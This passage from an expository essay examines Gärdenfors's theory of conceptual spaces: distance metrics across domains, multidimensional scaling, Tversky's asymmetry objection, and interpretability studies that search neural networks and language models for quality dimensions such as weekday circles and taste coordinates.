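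Suppose a green apple and a pear have the same hue but differ by 3 in saturation, 4 in brightness and 2 in sweetness. With every weight set to 1, the distance within the colour domain is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and sweetness adds 2, for a total of 7. If c is 0.1, their similarity is e^(−0.7), or about 0.50. Treating all the dimensions as one domain would give a distance of √(9 + 16 + 4) ≈ 5.39, and treating each as its own domain would give 3 + 4 + 2 = 9. The table compares the apple with two more invented fruits, and its last column shows the effect of grouping brightness with sweetness instead of with saturation.

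| Fruit | Differences from the apple (saturation, brightness, sweetness) | Colour and taste as domains | All Euclidean | All city-block | Brightness grouped with sweetness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pear | 3, 4, 2 | 7 | 5.39 | 9 | 7.47 |
| Gooseberry | 0, 5, 3 | 8 | 5.83 | 8 | 5.83 |
| Grape | 6, 0, 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

For the same fruits, the one most like the apple is the grape if colour and taste are the domains, the pear if Euclidean distance is used across all the dimensions, and the gooseberry with the odd grouping. Bechberger and Kühnberger require the dimension weights in each domain to add up to 1, so that a domain doesn't count for more just because it has more dimensions. The distance between the apple and the pear is then √12.5 + 2 ≈ 5.54, and the grape is still the nearest to the apple.

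In 2001 Johannesson tested whether people's judgements follow this rule by asking them to rate, on a 20-point scale, how different two coloured parallelograms looked. The shapes varied in height, tilt, saturation and brightness. Earlier studies had found height and tilt to be separable and saturation and brightness to be integral, so the textbook rule is to add the differences in height and tilt to the Euclidean distance between the colours.

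In Johannesson's pilot experiment, with twelve people, the textbook rule had a mean squared error of 14.9, against 4.1 for plain Euclidean distance over all four dimensions. Differences in colour had affected people's ratings less than differences in height and tilt, probably because they looked smaller, so he spaced the colours more widely in another experiment with fourteen people. This time the textbook rule had an error of 4.2 and plain Euclidean distance 7.8. Adding a Euclidean shape distance to a Euclidean colour distance gave a lower error than either, 2.3, even though height and tilt are supposed to be separable. Johannesson also tried pairing the dimensions differently, such as height with brightness and tilt with saturation. In both experiments, the best rule he could fit to these pairings had a larger error than the best rule for shape and colour. This is decent evidence that people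 treat shape and colour separately, but the evidence for the exact formula is much weaker.

The formula also explains why the coordinates of a word embedding are not quality dimensions. Rotating the axes can change a point's coordinates from (3, 4) to (5, 0). Its Euclidean distance from the origin is still 5, and all other Euclidean distances are also unchanged, but each coordinate now stands for something else. If only the distances between words matter in an embedding, its 50th coordinate has no meaning of its own. The point's city-block distance from the origin, however, drops from 7 to 5. In a conceptual space, one may therefore rotate the axes within a domain if their weights are equal, but not across domains such as colour and taste. The distances determine the domains more than the individual axes inside them.

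### Finding the dimensions

The oldest way to find the dimensions is to have an expert choose them, which can work very well. For example, phoneticians discovered that two frequencies in a vowel, its first two formants, are usually enough to identify it. When they plot vowels on these two dimensions, each vowel occupies a compact area. People could tell vowels apart long before anyone knew about formants.

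If nobody knows what the dimensions are, researchers can try to work back to them from judgements of similarity. The usual method is multidimensional scaling, which Johannesson (1996), in *Obtaining Psychologically Motivated Spaces with MDS*, compares to drawing a map from a table of the distances between cities. People first rate how different each pair of items is. A program places the items in a space with a chosen number of dimensions, measures the distances between them, and compares these with the ratings. It then moves each pair closer together or farther apart, in proportion to the error, and repeats this until the fit is good enough. A common measure of misfit is the stress,

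Stress = √( Σ (dᵢⱼ − d̂ᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ² )

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between items i and j on the map and d̂ᵢⱼ is the distance that the ratings call for. In the metric version, d̂ᵢⱼ is the rating itself. The non-metric version keeps only the order of the ratings, so a pair that people rate as more different should end up farther apart, by however much.

Suppose the dissimilarity ratings for three fruits are 3 for A and B, 4 for B and C, and 5 for A and C. If the program puts them on a line at 0, 3 and 7, then A and C are 7 apart instead of 5, and the stress is √(4/74) ≈ 0.23. Moving them to 0, 2.5 and 6 spreads the error across all three pairs and lowers the stress to about 0.17. No arrangement on a line has zero stress. In two dimensions, the fruits can form a right-angled triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5, which reduces the stress to zero.

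Adding dimensions never makes the best possible fit worse, so choosing the number with the lowest stress, as in the recipe in Scholz (2025), *Conceptual Spaces Between Mind and World*, would favour ever larger spaces. Johannesson instead looks for an "elbow", the point after which another dimension lowers the stress only a little. If the stress falls from 0.30 to 0.18 to 0.05 to 0.04 as the number of dimensions goes from one to four, three is the natural choice. Real curves often have a less clear elbow. Verheyen, Ameel and Storms (2007), in *Determining the dimensionality in spatial representations of semantic concepts*, complain that researchers often choose the number by subjective criteria and say little about how they chose it.

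The axes of the finished map have no names, and if the distances are Euclidean, the map can be rotated without changing them. To name a direction, a researcher collects other measurements of the same items, such as people's ratings of how sweet each fruit is, and looks for the weighted sum of coordinates that best predicts them. Johannesson repeats the advice that the sum should account for about 90 per cent of the variation in these measurements, though researchers sometimes accept less. The researcher has to think of a property before testing for it. If people judged the fruits by how easy they are to peel, and nobody measured that, the direction will still be on the map, but it will have no name or the wrong one.

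A map made this way also gives no position for a fruit that nobody has rated. Bechberger and Kühnberger (2021), in *Grounding Psychological Shape Space in Convolutional Neural Networks*, addressed this problem with machine learning. They started with a study in which 62 people rated the visual similarity of sixty line drawings, and trained an image network to predict where each drawing lay in the resulting four-dimensional space. Sixty examples are far too few for such a network, so they made 2,000 altered copies of each drawing and also trained the network to classify tens of thousands of other sketches. They did not rotate or flip the sixty drawings, because orientation was one of the directions that people's ratings had revealed. Training on both tasks at once worked best, though the results depended a good deal on the number of dimensions. The network extends a space that came from human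 ratings, which is different from looking for a space that a network has formed for itself.

### Shapes, relatives and chess

Shape is harder for the theory to represent than colour or pitch, although people recognise shapes without effort. Gärdenfors mostly relies on a model by David Marr and Keith Nishihara, who described an animal's body as a set of cylinders, each with a length, a width, and an angle and position relative to the cylinder it is attached to. A snake might need one cylinder and a horse six or more. As Bechberger and Kühnberger point out, the snake and the horse then don't lie in the same space, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between them.

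Scaling avoids the problem by giving every shape the same number of coordinates, but it doesn't settle what that number should be. The study of sixty line drawings found that three to five dimensions struck a good balance. Morgenstern and colleagues applied scaling to 109 computer measurements of 25,000 animal silhouettes and got 22 dimensions. Predictions from these dimensions for new shapes correlated at 0.91 with human ratings. The two studies used different materials, so their results don't contradict each other, but they give little reason to think that psychologists are close to agreeing on a shape space.

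Kinship poses a different problem because there is nothing continuous to measure. Gärdenfors suggests counting the steps between two people in the family tree. A sister is two steps away, up to a parent and down again, and a first cousin is four. This gives a real distance, by which a sister is a closer relative than a cousin. But a grandmother is also two steps away, and few people would say that she and a sister are related to them in the same way. Gärdenfors and Löhndorf accept kinship as merely an ordered structure, and they even accept dimensions with only two values, such as gender. That makes the theory more widely applicable, but a dimension with two values is very hard to tell from the yes-or-no features they wanted to replace.

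Artefacts raise a similar difficulty. Chairs vary so much in shape that their use for sitting seems to be what unites them. Gärdenfors therefore proposes to describe functions through the actions an object allows, and actions through patterns of force. He presents this as a research programme, and the dimensions of most functions are still unknown.

Abstract concepts are even harder to model. Banaee and Lowry (2025), in *Abstract Concept Modelling in Conceptual Spaces*, built a space for chess strategies such as attacking the king or sacrificing a piece for a better position. The space has seven dimensions in three domains: control of the centre and coordination of the pieces; material, mobility and space; and pressure and vulnerability. A program scores each position on these dimensions, so a game traces a path through the space. The program recognises a strategy when the path stays in that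 strategy's region for several moves while moving towards the region's middle. In two master games, the strategies it recognised agreed with the experts' commentary.

The dimensions are easy to interpret because Banaee and Lowry picked them by hand, along with the boundaries of the regions. They acknowledge that they have no method for discovering either from data, and that two annotated games are not a systematic test. The domains are also looser than Gärdenfors's definition requires. Banaee and Lowry group dimensions that tend to occur together in play, but correlated dimensions can still be separable. Applying the definition literally would make all seven dimensions integral, because any chess position has a value on each of them. The labels are also used inconsistently, with an attack on the king described as low in vulnerability in one passage and high in another.

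Some dimensions also vary between cultures. Gärdenfors's example is time, which some cultures conceive as a circle in which the same events return. Last spring and next spring may be closer together on this circle than on the Western line. For such dimensions, a researcher has to find out the dimension's shape as well as whether it exists, and the answers may differ between cultures.

### Tversky's objection

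The psychologist Amos Tversky (1977) argued in *Features of Similarity* that dissimilarity often does not behave like distance, contrary to the assumption made so far. A distance measure must satisfy three conditions. First, everything is at distance zero from itself, and no distance is less than zero. Second, the distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a. Third, going from a to c directly is never longer than going by way of b.

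Tversky's best evidence concerns symmetry. He gave 69 Israeli students 21 pairs of countries and asked which of two statements they preferred for each pair. For one pair, 66 of them chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" and only three chose the reverse. Preferring one wording does not prove a difference in similarity, so he also had two groups of 77 students rate the same pairs in opposite orders. On average, they rated the less prominent country as more similar to the more prominent one than the other way round. The asymmetry also appeared when people identified letters flashed briefly on a screen. They mistook a letter for a standard that contained it (F for E, for example) 17.1 per cent of the time, and made the opposite mistake 12.4 per cent of the time.

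He argues against the third condition with an example rather than an experiment. Jamaica was similar to Cuba in location, and Cuba was similar to Russia in politics, but Jamaica and Russia were not similar at all. Under the exponential formula, the condition implies that the similarity of Jamaica to Russia is at least the similarity of Jamaica to Cuba multiplied by that of Cuba to Russia. If both of those are 0.7, it must be at least 0.49.

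Tversky proposed to compare sets of features instead. If A and B are the features of a and b, then the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θ·f(A and B) − α·f(A but not B) − β·f(B but not A)

where f measures how prominent a set of features is. People attend more to the subject of a comparison than to the thing they compare it with, so α is larger than β. Suppose North Korea and China share features worth 5, North Korea has others worth 2 and China has others worth 6, with θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25. Then North Korea's similarity to China is 5 − 1 − 1.5 = 2.5, and China's similarity to North Korea is 5 − 3 − 0.5 = 1.5. Tversky's features can even imitate a dimension, if each louder tone has all the features of the softer ones and some more.

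Defenders of geometry can reply that the weights in the distance formula change with the context, as Bechberger and Kühnberger say they do. Suppose Jamaica is at (0, 0), Cuba at (1, 9) and Russia at (10, 10), where the first number stands for geography and the second for politics. With equal weights of 1, Cuba is 10 from both Jamaica and Russia, which are 20 from each other, so the third condition holds. But someone who compares Jamaica with Cuba thinks mainly of geography. If geography has a weight of 1.8 and politics 0.2, the distance between them is 3.6. Someone who compares Cuba with Russia thinks mainly of politics, and swapping the weights makes that distance 3.6 too. Comparing Jamaica with Russia brings neither dimension to mind in particular, so the weights stay equal and the distance stays 20, far more than 3.6 + 3.6. Each set of weights gives a proper distance, but switching between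 them violates the third condition. If the weights also depend on which country is mentioned first, judgements can be asymmetrical.

This account of Jamaica and Cuba is plausible, but almost any pattern of judgements will fit if one may choose new weights for every pair after seeing the data. Tversky's model has adjustable numbers too, but he had a separate group of students say which country in each pair was more prominent, and he used their answers to predict the direction of the asymmetry. A geometric model needs a rule of that kind for its weights. The flashed letters are also hard to explain with a geometric model, since it is not clear what change of context would make F more like E than E is like F. In *Modelling metric violations in (geometric) conceptual spaces*, Kaushik and Thompson (2024) still describe such effects as difficult to capture with modern geometric representations.

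Tversky did not reject distance altogether. He thought dimensions suited colours and tones, while features suited faces and countries. He accepted that symmetry holds in many settings and is a useful approximation in others, and his model predicts it when the question has no direction, as in "How similar are these two to each other?" His evidence therefore limits where we should expect a conceptual space to work well, but most of the theory's best examples come from domains within that limit.

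### Does the theory fix the list?

Gärdenfors describes concepts by their dimensions but doesn't list those dimensions, although a list would make his theory easier to test. He says that a complete list is impossible. He believes that some dimensions, such as colour and ordinary space, are largely innate, that children and adults learn others, and that cultures and sciences add more. In 2004 he said that the main obstacle to applying the theory was not knowing the relevant dimensions, and that the ones whose structure was known were almost all perceptual.

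Gärdenfors argues that the innate dimensions are not arbitrary. Kaipainen and Hautamäki quote his view that our dimensions have been "selected to fit the surrounding world". An animal that badly misjudged where things were would not have survived long. This argument is reasonable for space, and perhaps for colour, but evolution can hardly have selected for a sense of pawn structure in chess. Gärdenfors also discusses a suggestion by the psychologist Jennifer Freyd that concepts may fall into neat spaces because people have to share them, and a few common dimensions make sharing easier. If she is right, a tidy space that researchers recover from people's use of words may be better evidence about communication than about how the brain stores concepts.

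Scholz is not troubled by the lack of a list of dimensions. He compares conceptual spaces to maps, and one can draw many good maps of the same landscape. But a map can also be wrong, and it is hard to show that a conceptual space is wrong if researchers may add a new kind of dimension whenever the old ones fail. This matters for Gärdenfors's claim that natural concepts are convex regions. A region can be convex in one space and not in another, so the claim has content only if somebody fixes the dimensions before looking at the regions.

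Laboratory work identifies the quality dimensions of colour and sound independently of the concepts in question. For chess strategies and most other abstract concepts, nobody has yet found a way to identify the dimensions that doesn't depend on the researcher's own idea of what they are. A trained network also has no evolutionary past from which to infer its dimensions. Researchers who search a network for a conceptual space can therefore take the general structure from Gärdenfors, but not the specific dimensions.

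## Finding dimensions and domains inside a network

A quality dimension in a trained network could be a single neuron, a direction in the space of activation vectors, a flat subspace or a curved manifold. Each candidate can fail in a different way, and a search that assumes the wrong one can miss a dimension that is there.

### What could carry a dimension

A neuron matches the dimension of sweetness if its activity rises as the network processes sweeter foods and stays about the same when foods differ only in some other way, such as colour. A neuron that responds equally to everything sweet does not match, because its activity shows whether a food is sweet but not how sweet it is. The match also fails if the activity peaks at one degree of sweetness and falls off on both sides. For example, if a neuron's activity is 1 for a food with sweetness 5 and drops by 0.2 for every step away from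 5, an activity of 0.6 means a sweetness of either 3 or 7, and telling which requires looking at another neuron.

Haider et al. (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, tie concepts to ranges of a neuron's activity instead of to the whole neuron. Intervening only within one concept's range damaged other concepts much less than masking the whole neuron did. Such a range resembles a property in Gärdenfors's sense, which is a region of a space, here an interval on a line. But the intervals on a quality dimension must also be ordered so that a value on the border between two of them stands for something intermediate. A neuron does not meet this condition if one range stands for sweetness and the next for tax law.

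A direction, given by a vector v of length 1, assigns each activation vector h the coordinate v · h. The direction represents sweetness if these coordinates order foods correctly from least to most sweet. If the dimension has a measure of distance as well as an order, equal differences in sweetness should also produce roughly equal differences in the coordinate. A probe can separate sweet foods from other foods without meeting these conditions. For example, it may put honey and vinegar on the correct sides but still put bread, milk and carrots in the wrong order.

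Representing a dimension that closes on itself, such as the days of the week, takes a plane rather than a single direction. If the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at the far right, Monday's horizontal coordinate is 1. Tuesday and Sunday share a coordinate of 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday share −0.22, and Thursday and Friday share −0.90. Choosing another direction changes which days end up close together, but any single direction flattens the circle so that its two halves overlap.

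A subspace with more than one dimension, the simplest being a plane, could represent a whole domain. For colour, distances within the subspace should agree with the similarities between colours, and changing a fruit's shape should not move the point that represents its colour. The individual axes do not need names, because rotating them does not change Euclidean distances. But if a smaller subspace works just as well, that counts against the larger one.

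A network can keep colour and taste in perpendicular subspaces without combining them by Gärdenfors's rule, which put the green apple and the pear 7 apart. If its subspaces hold the same differences, the ordinary distance between its activation vectors for the two fruits is only 5.39, as if colour and taste were a single domain. Two perpendicular subspaces are therefore weak evidence of two domains unless someone also finds out how later layers combine the differences.

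Distance on a curved manifold can be measured in a straight line or along the curve, and the results can differ. If the months lie evenly on a circle, January is 6 times as far from July as from February along the circle, which matches the calendar. In a straight line it is only about 3.9 times as far, because the line to July cuts through the centre, where there is no month. One can draw a curve through any finite set of points, so a curve through the twelve months means little unless the dates between them also lie on it. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Anthropic reported geometric structure behind the way a language model carries out a counting task, so curved representations are a serious possibility.

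The number of dimensions a feature has may not matter much for interpretability tools. Anthropic distinguishes the claim that features are one-dimensional from the claim that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, and regards linearity as the deeper property. Most current methods could adapt to features with several dimensions, but they would struggle if features were not linear. A feature's shape matters more to someone looking for conceptual spaces, because whether a quality forms a line or a circle is part of what the theory tries to describe.

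### Irreducible features and integral dimensions

Any two directions span a plane, so two unrelated features, such as sweetness and the past tense, could pass for a single feature with two dimensions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, proposed a definition that rules this out. They define a feature as a function that assigns a list of d numbers to every input in some set, and they call the feature active on those inputs. It is reducible if one can rotate and shift its coordinates so that they split into two groups, a and b, that meet one of two conditions. One condition is statistical independence:

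p(a, b) = p(a) · p(b)

Here p is the probability of the values across the inputs on which the feature is active, so the equation means that knowing a doesn't help us predict b. The paper's example is latitude and longitude. The other condition is that a and b are never active at the same time, as when a network has a separate arrow for each breed of dog. A feature is irreducible if no combination of rotation and shift can make it meet either condition.

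The circle of weekdays passes this test. At most two days share any horizontal position, so knowing a day's horizontal position reveals a lot about its vertical position, however the circle is rotated. There is also no direction along which most of the days have the value zero. A round, bell-shaped cloud of points fails the test because its horizontal and vertical positions are independent.

Real activation vectors rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. The separability index is the mutual information between a and b, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, at whichever rotation makes it smallest. The mixture index is the largest share of inputs that any one direction places close to zero. A feature looks irreducible if the separability index is high and the mixture index is low. (Despite the name, a high separability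 index means that the feature is hard to separate.)

Sparse autoencoders tend to learn many arrows in the same plane. Two arrows would be enough to span the plane of the weekdays, but most days would then need both, and the training penalises every extra arrow in use. Learning more arrows in the plane, such as one for each day, reduces this penalty. To find candidates, Engels and colleagues therefore grouped arrows that point in similar directions, rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time, and examined the shape of the resulting cloud of points.

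They applied this method to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and to Mistral 7B, a larger open model. In GPT-2 they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. Among 1,000 groups of arrows, these ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of the two scores. The team had already identified the circles by eye, so the ranking is more a check on the scores than a blind discovery. When the scores were combined differently, the months dropped to 105th. The full shapes are closer to cones than circles, because the points usually vary most in intensity, which changes the radius.

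A network may arrange the days of the week in a circle without the positions between them meaning anything. Engels and colleagues tested this and found that Mistral 7B placed "very early on Monday" closer to Sunday and "very late on Monday" closer to Tuesday, as expected if the circle represents time. Intervening on the circles also changed models' answers to calendar questions.

This is the clearest case of discovering a structure that a network already had, because nobody designed these models to arrange the days of the week in a circle. It also helps with a weakness of sparse autoencoders, which produce long lists of directions without showing which ones belong together. But Engels and colleagues found few interpretable features with several dimensions, and they did not know why. There may be few such features, most may have more than two dimensions, the grouping may have missed some,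 or people may have failed to recognise some when they saw them.

An irreducible feature is a bit like a domain. In both cases, the coordinates belong together, and one may rotate the axes within the group. But the tests for belonging together are different. Gärdenfors asks whether an object can have a value on one dimension without having a value on the other, while Engels and colleagues ask whether one value is informative about the other. Latitude and longitude belong together by Gärdenfors's test because every place with a latitude has a longitude, and ordinary space is one of his standard domains. But one can infer little about a town's longitude from its latitude, so Engels and colleagues count the pair as reducible.

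The statistical test can also combine dimensions from different domains into one feature. Suppose a network has one direction for sweetness and one for the darkness of a fruit's skin, and the only fruits in its inputs are bananas. If a ripening banana sweetens quickly at first and slowly later, while its skin darkens slowly at first and quickly later, the points lie along a bent curve, and no rotation makes the two coordinates independent. The test then counts sweetness and darkness as one irreducible feature, although taste and colour are different domains. Adding lemons, dates and chocolate to the inputs might remove the dependence without any change to the network.

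Engels and colleagues also count dimensions differently from Gärdenfors. They treat the weekday circle as two-dimensional because it needs a plane to contain it. Gärdenfors treats hue as a single quality dimension even though it is a circle, so he would presumably count the weekday circle as one dimension too. It is closer to his example of cultures that conceive of time as a circle than to a domain such as colour, which has several integral dimensions. The weekday circle, the best-known multi-dimensional feature in a language model, is therefore good evidence for a curved quality dimension but much weaker evidence for a domain.

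### Do readable neurons make the middle level unnecessary?

Gärdenfors complained that a network could categorise its inputs correctly without anyone knowing what its activity meant. Research from 2026 answers much of this complaint. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if one treats their positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap's work at Anthropic, published in November, supports this with evidence from neurons' outputs, as the neurons they sampled rarely contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Arora and colleagues built a method that traces which neurons cause a particular output, without first translating them into the features of a sparse autoencoder.

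If these findings hold for other models, researchers may need only the neurons and their labels to explain why a model wrote a certain word. The argument that we need a conceptual level because the neural level is unreadable is weaker than it was in 1997.

Gärdenfors's other argument, about similarity, mostly holds even when neurons are readable. Suppose a network has one neuron for lemons, one for oranges and one for bread, all correctly labeled. A reader can tell from the labels that lemons are more like oranges than like bread only by already knowing about food. Finding out whether the network treats them that way requires comparing patterns of activity across many neurons. Cammarata's condition about signs also matters here. If a neuron has one function when its activity is positive and an unrelated function when it is negative, both functions may be readable, but the neuron is still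 not a quality dimension because zero is not a midpoint between them.

Balkenius and Gärdenfors (2016), in *Spaces in the Brain*, had already allowed for neurons that can be interpreted individually. They call the single-neuron and whole-population views "equally valid". In one of their examples, neurons in a monkey's motor cortex each respond most strongly to arm movements in one preferred direction. Suppose one neuron prefers movement to the right and has a response of 0.6, while another prefers movement upwards and has a response of 0.8. If we multiply each preferred direction by the neuron's response and add the results, we get the arrow (0.6, 0.8), which points about 53 degrees above the horizontal. We can describe exactly what each neuron responds to, but we need both responses to work out which way the arm will move.

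The conceptual level is no longer the only readable description of a network, if it ever was. To be useful, it has to describe similarity and betweenness more briefly than a list of neurons does. One could test this by giving some people a list of labelled neurons and others a map with a few dimensions, then asking them all to predict how a model will treat a fruit they have not seen it process.

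### Networks with the space built in

GPT-2 already had its circles when researchers looked for them. Most earlier work connecting neural networks with conceptual spaces started with a chosen space instead. Some researchers designed or trained a network to have one, while others took a space from human judgements and fitted a network's activation vectors to it. Success with the first approach shows that a network can have a conceptual space, and success with the second shows that its activation vectors contain information about human judgements. Neither result shows that networks form conceptual spaces without being designed or trained to do so.

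Balkenius and Gärdenfors worked with radial basis function networks, in which each unit of the middle layer responds to inputs near its stored prototype. The output layer combines these responses using learned weights. With five stored faces, the middle layer turns any new face into a list of five similarities. The lists approximately preserve the distances between the original inputs, so similar faces get similar lists.

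Balkenius and Gärdenfors argue from such cases that psychological spaces emerge from neural ones through a reduction in dimensions that preserves similarities. They relied on existing neuroscience results rather than running their own experiment. For example, Young and Yamane recorded many neurons in monkeys looking at faces and used multidimensional scaling to reduce the recordings to a few dimensions. Two dimensions accounted for most of the variation in each of two brain regions. Balkenius and Gärdenfors caution that this number is probably an artefact of the experiment, and that the monkeys may have had more dimensions available for harder comparisons. The map is the researchers' description of the brain's activity, and Balkenius and Gärdenfors note that the brain never needs to decode its activity into such a map until it produces a movement.

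Chella and colleagues also interpret a set of these units as a set of integral quality dimensions. That seems wrong. Suppose the inputs are drinks that differ only in sweetness and sourness, and the network's middle layer has five units. Each drink produces a list of five numbers, but all the possible lists lie on a curved two-dimensional surface, or manifold. Similarly, a hiker's distances from five villages are enough to work out the hiker's position, but the hiker moves in only two dimensions. In such a network, the manifold is a better candidate for the domain than the units are.

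Finding the right number of dimensions does not guarantee finding the right space. Balkenius and Gärdenfors point out that human colour vision has three dimensions both in the eye's receptors and in perception. The space of receptor responses is a cube, but the space of perceived colours is a double cone. Nothing in the receptors corresponds to the circle of hues, so a researcher who studied only the receptors would find three dimensions of colour but miss hue.

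Radial basis functions need inputs in which distance already means something, and somebody has to provide them. In *Towards Grounding Conceptual Spaces in Neural Representations*, Bechberger and Kühnberger (2017) proposed using an InfoGAN to get dimensions from unlabelled images. An InfoGAN has a generator that turns random numbers into images and a discriminator that is trained to distinguish these images from real ones. The discriminator is also trained to estimate a few of the random numbers, called latent variables, from the image alone. This trains the generator to give each latent variable a visible effect on the image. In the original InfoGAN experiments on handwritten digits, the latent variables came to control the type of digit, its rotation and the thickness of the stroke.

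Bechberger and Kühnberger suggested treating each of a network's latent variables as a quality dimension. They wanted to use this for shape, which has no agreed list of dimensions, and to calculate colour directly with a standard formula. To keep colour out of the shape domain, one could train the network only on black shapes against a white background, or penalise latent variables that correlate with the known colour dimensions.

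This was a plan without results, and it only partly avoids choosing the answer in advance. The training data determine what the latent variables mean, but the designer decides how many there are and how their values are distributed. The digit example also shows that an interpretable variable need not be a quality dimension. Rotation and thickness vary by degree, but digit type does not, since a 5 does not look halfway between a 4 and a 6.

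Shaikh, Zemljič and colleagues (2022), in *The Conceptual VAE*, chose colour, size, shape and vertical position as the domains before training. They generated 3,000 simple pictures of single shapes, with three possible values in each domain, and gave each picture four labels, such as "blue, small, circle, top". Their network, a variational autoencoder, compresses a picture into one number for each domain and two spare numbers for anything else, then rebuilds the picture from them. It represents each number by a bell curve with a mean and a variance. Each word also has a bell curve in its own domain, and training pulls the colour curve for a blue picture towards the curve for "blue".

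On 300 test pictures, the closest word was always correct for colour and shape, and was correct 99 per cent of the time for size and 97 per cent for position. Shaikh and colleagues then tried 12,000 pictures with only one label each. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent for colour and shape and fell to 95 per cent for size and 92 per cent for position. The separation between domains was good but incomplete, since some information about size appeared in one of the spare numbers.

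The labels specified which dimension was for colour, so the network did not discover that dimension itself. It learned the order of the words during training, since their curves started in random positions. After training, "medium" lay at −0.20, between "small" at −0.93 and "large" at 0.56. In a version with seven colours, the network ordered them blue, indigo, violet, red, orange, yellow, green.

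This is the order of the rainbow, but blue and green, which are neighbours in the rainbow and on the circle of hues, are at opposite ends. Other runs had different colours at the ends. The network had only one straight dimension for colour, so it had to cut the circle somewhere. It still classified the colours with an accuracy above 90 per cent, so its accuracy did not reveal that the designers had given the domain the wrong shape.

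### Human spaces fitted to networks

Researchers can avoid choosing the dimensions themselves by asking people which things look alike. Bechberger and Kypridemou (2018), in *Mapping Images to Psychological Similarity Spaces Using Neural Networks*, used an existing study in which people had arranged 64 images of unfamiliar objects on a screen, 20 at a time, with similar objects close together. Bechberger and Kypridemou used multidimensional scaling to turn these arrangements into spaces of two, four and eight dimensions. They then ran the images through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify photographs, and took the 2,048 activity values from its second-to-last layer. From these values, they trained a linear regression, which computes weighted sums, to predict each object's position in the similarity space.

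Because they had only 64 images, they made 1,000 altered copies of each. They trained the regression on the copies of all but one object, tested it on the copies of that object, and repeated this for every object. As a control, they shuffled the objects' positions in the space, which should destroy any real relation between an image and its position. The first four columns of the table give the number of dimensions and the average errors on the test images, as they reported them. The last two columns give the errors of the regressions multiplied by the square root of the number of dimensions.

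| Dimensions | Best simple guess | Shuffled positions | Correct positions | Shuffled, rescaled | Correct, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.333 | 0.227 | 0.471 | 0.322 |
| 4 | 0.460 | 0.247 | 0.178 | 0.494 | 0.356 |
| 8 | 0.460 | 0.189 | 0.129 | 0.535 | 0.364 |

A regression trained on shuffled positions should do no better on a new object than a simple guess that puts every object at the centre of the space, but its reported error is much lower. Bechberger and Kypridemou suggest that shuffling may have left some structure in place, but more likely they averaged the regressions' errors over the coordinates and measured the errors of the simple guesses as whole distances. When the errors are put on the same scale, the shuffled regression does worse than guessing, as expected.

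The main result still holds after rescaling, because the regression on correct positions does better than the guess. But the rescaled error rises slightly as dimensions are added, which undermines their finding that more dimensions make the task easier. With the rescaled figures, the regression accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in the four-dimensional space, close to the 39 per cent that Bechberger and Kühnberger cite from a later study with a similar method.

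The regression also did far better on the images it had learned from than on new ones. The objects differed in colour, shape and size together, so the space produced from people's judgements was not divided into domains either. Bechberger and Kühnberger addressed this by studying shape, using sixty line drawings. They trained a network only to classify sketches, froze its weights, and fitted a regression from its activity to the four-dimensional shape space. This accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in the drawings' positions, or 52 per cent with a penalty on large weights. Training the network to classify sketches and predict the drawings' positions in the shape space at the same time raised the figure to 58 per cent. With a two-dimensional space, their best result was 61 per cent, which they considered too low for practical use.

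The frozen network is better evidence of what networks learn by themselves, because it was never trained on human ratings of shape. A weighted sum of its activity values still recovered about half the variation in the human shape space. Distances in the network matched people's ratings less well. For two randomly chosen pairs of drawings, the distances and ratings agreed on which pair was more alike only about 64 per cent of the time, where chance would be 50. So the human shape space was partly recoverable from the network, but it was not the network's own similarity space. The training task also mattered. Networks trained to reconstruct sketches instead of classifying them allowed at most 26 per cent of the variation to be recovered, perhaps because they had to keep local detail that people ignore when they compare shapes.

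Language models pose a harder problem, because people seldom write down what everyone can see or taste. The phrase "green banana" is more common in text than "yellow banana", although bananas are typically yellow. *Extracting Conceptual Spaces from LLMs Using Prototype Embeddings* (Kumar, Chatterjee and Schockaert, 2025) tries to obtain dimensions such as sweetness from a model's vector for a description of a prototype, such as "a very sweet food". Subtracting the vector of an unsweet food from that of a sweet one could also give a direction for sweetness, but if banana is the only sweet example, that direction may stand for yellowness.

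The procedure starts with a prompt that asks the model to describe a food, such as a banana, in one word. The activation vector at the last token of the prompt, scaled to length 1, represents the food. The phrase "a very sweet food" gets a vector in the same way. The food's coordinate for sweetness is then

sweetness(banana) = vector(banana) · vector("a very sweet food")

and the same formula with other descriptions gives saltiness, sourness, bitterness, fattiness and umami. Kumar and colleagues tested these coordinates on 590 foods that people had rated, by checking how often they put two foods in the right order.

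Llama 3 8B, an open model, averaged 53.5 per cent accuracy, barely better than chance. The vectors for the descriptions lay in a different part of the space from those for the foods. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained the model further on 123 general properties, such as "long river", each with seven examples and some properties that the examples lack. They also trained it to rank rocks, smells and pieces of music by people's ratings, but left out the taste ratings. Average accuracy on taste rose to about 73 per cent. It was 79 per cent for saltiness and about 78 per cent for sweetness, but only 61 per cent for bitterness. Larger models were not consistently better.

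Extra training with the 123 properties alone was enough to reach 72.4 per cent. Those 861 examples can hardly have taught the model how salty hundreds of foods are, so much of the information about taste was probably there already. It is less clear whether the original model had a usable dimension of sweetness. Kumar and colleagues tried to align the descriptions with the foods by a fixed linear transformation, without changing the model, but their preliminary results were not competitive. The coordinates that work belong to the retrained model, and the six tastes came from the human ratings. The method therefore trains a model to express its information along dimensions that people have chosen, rather than discovering which dimensions of taste the model already had.

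For sweetness, the coordinates also correlate with people's average ratings at 0.75, so they account for about 57 per cent of the variation, compared with the 90 per cent that Johannesson used as a rule of thumb for naming a direction on a map of similarities. Most of the errors are for foods in the middle of the range. The retrained model places coffee with sugar far too high and cola too low, but it classifies nearly all of the sweetest foods as sweet. A detector for sweet foods would produce much the same pattern.

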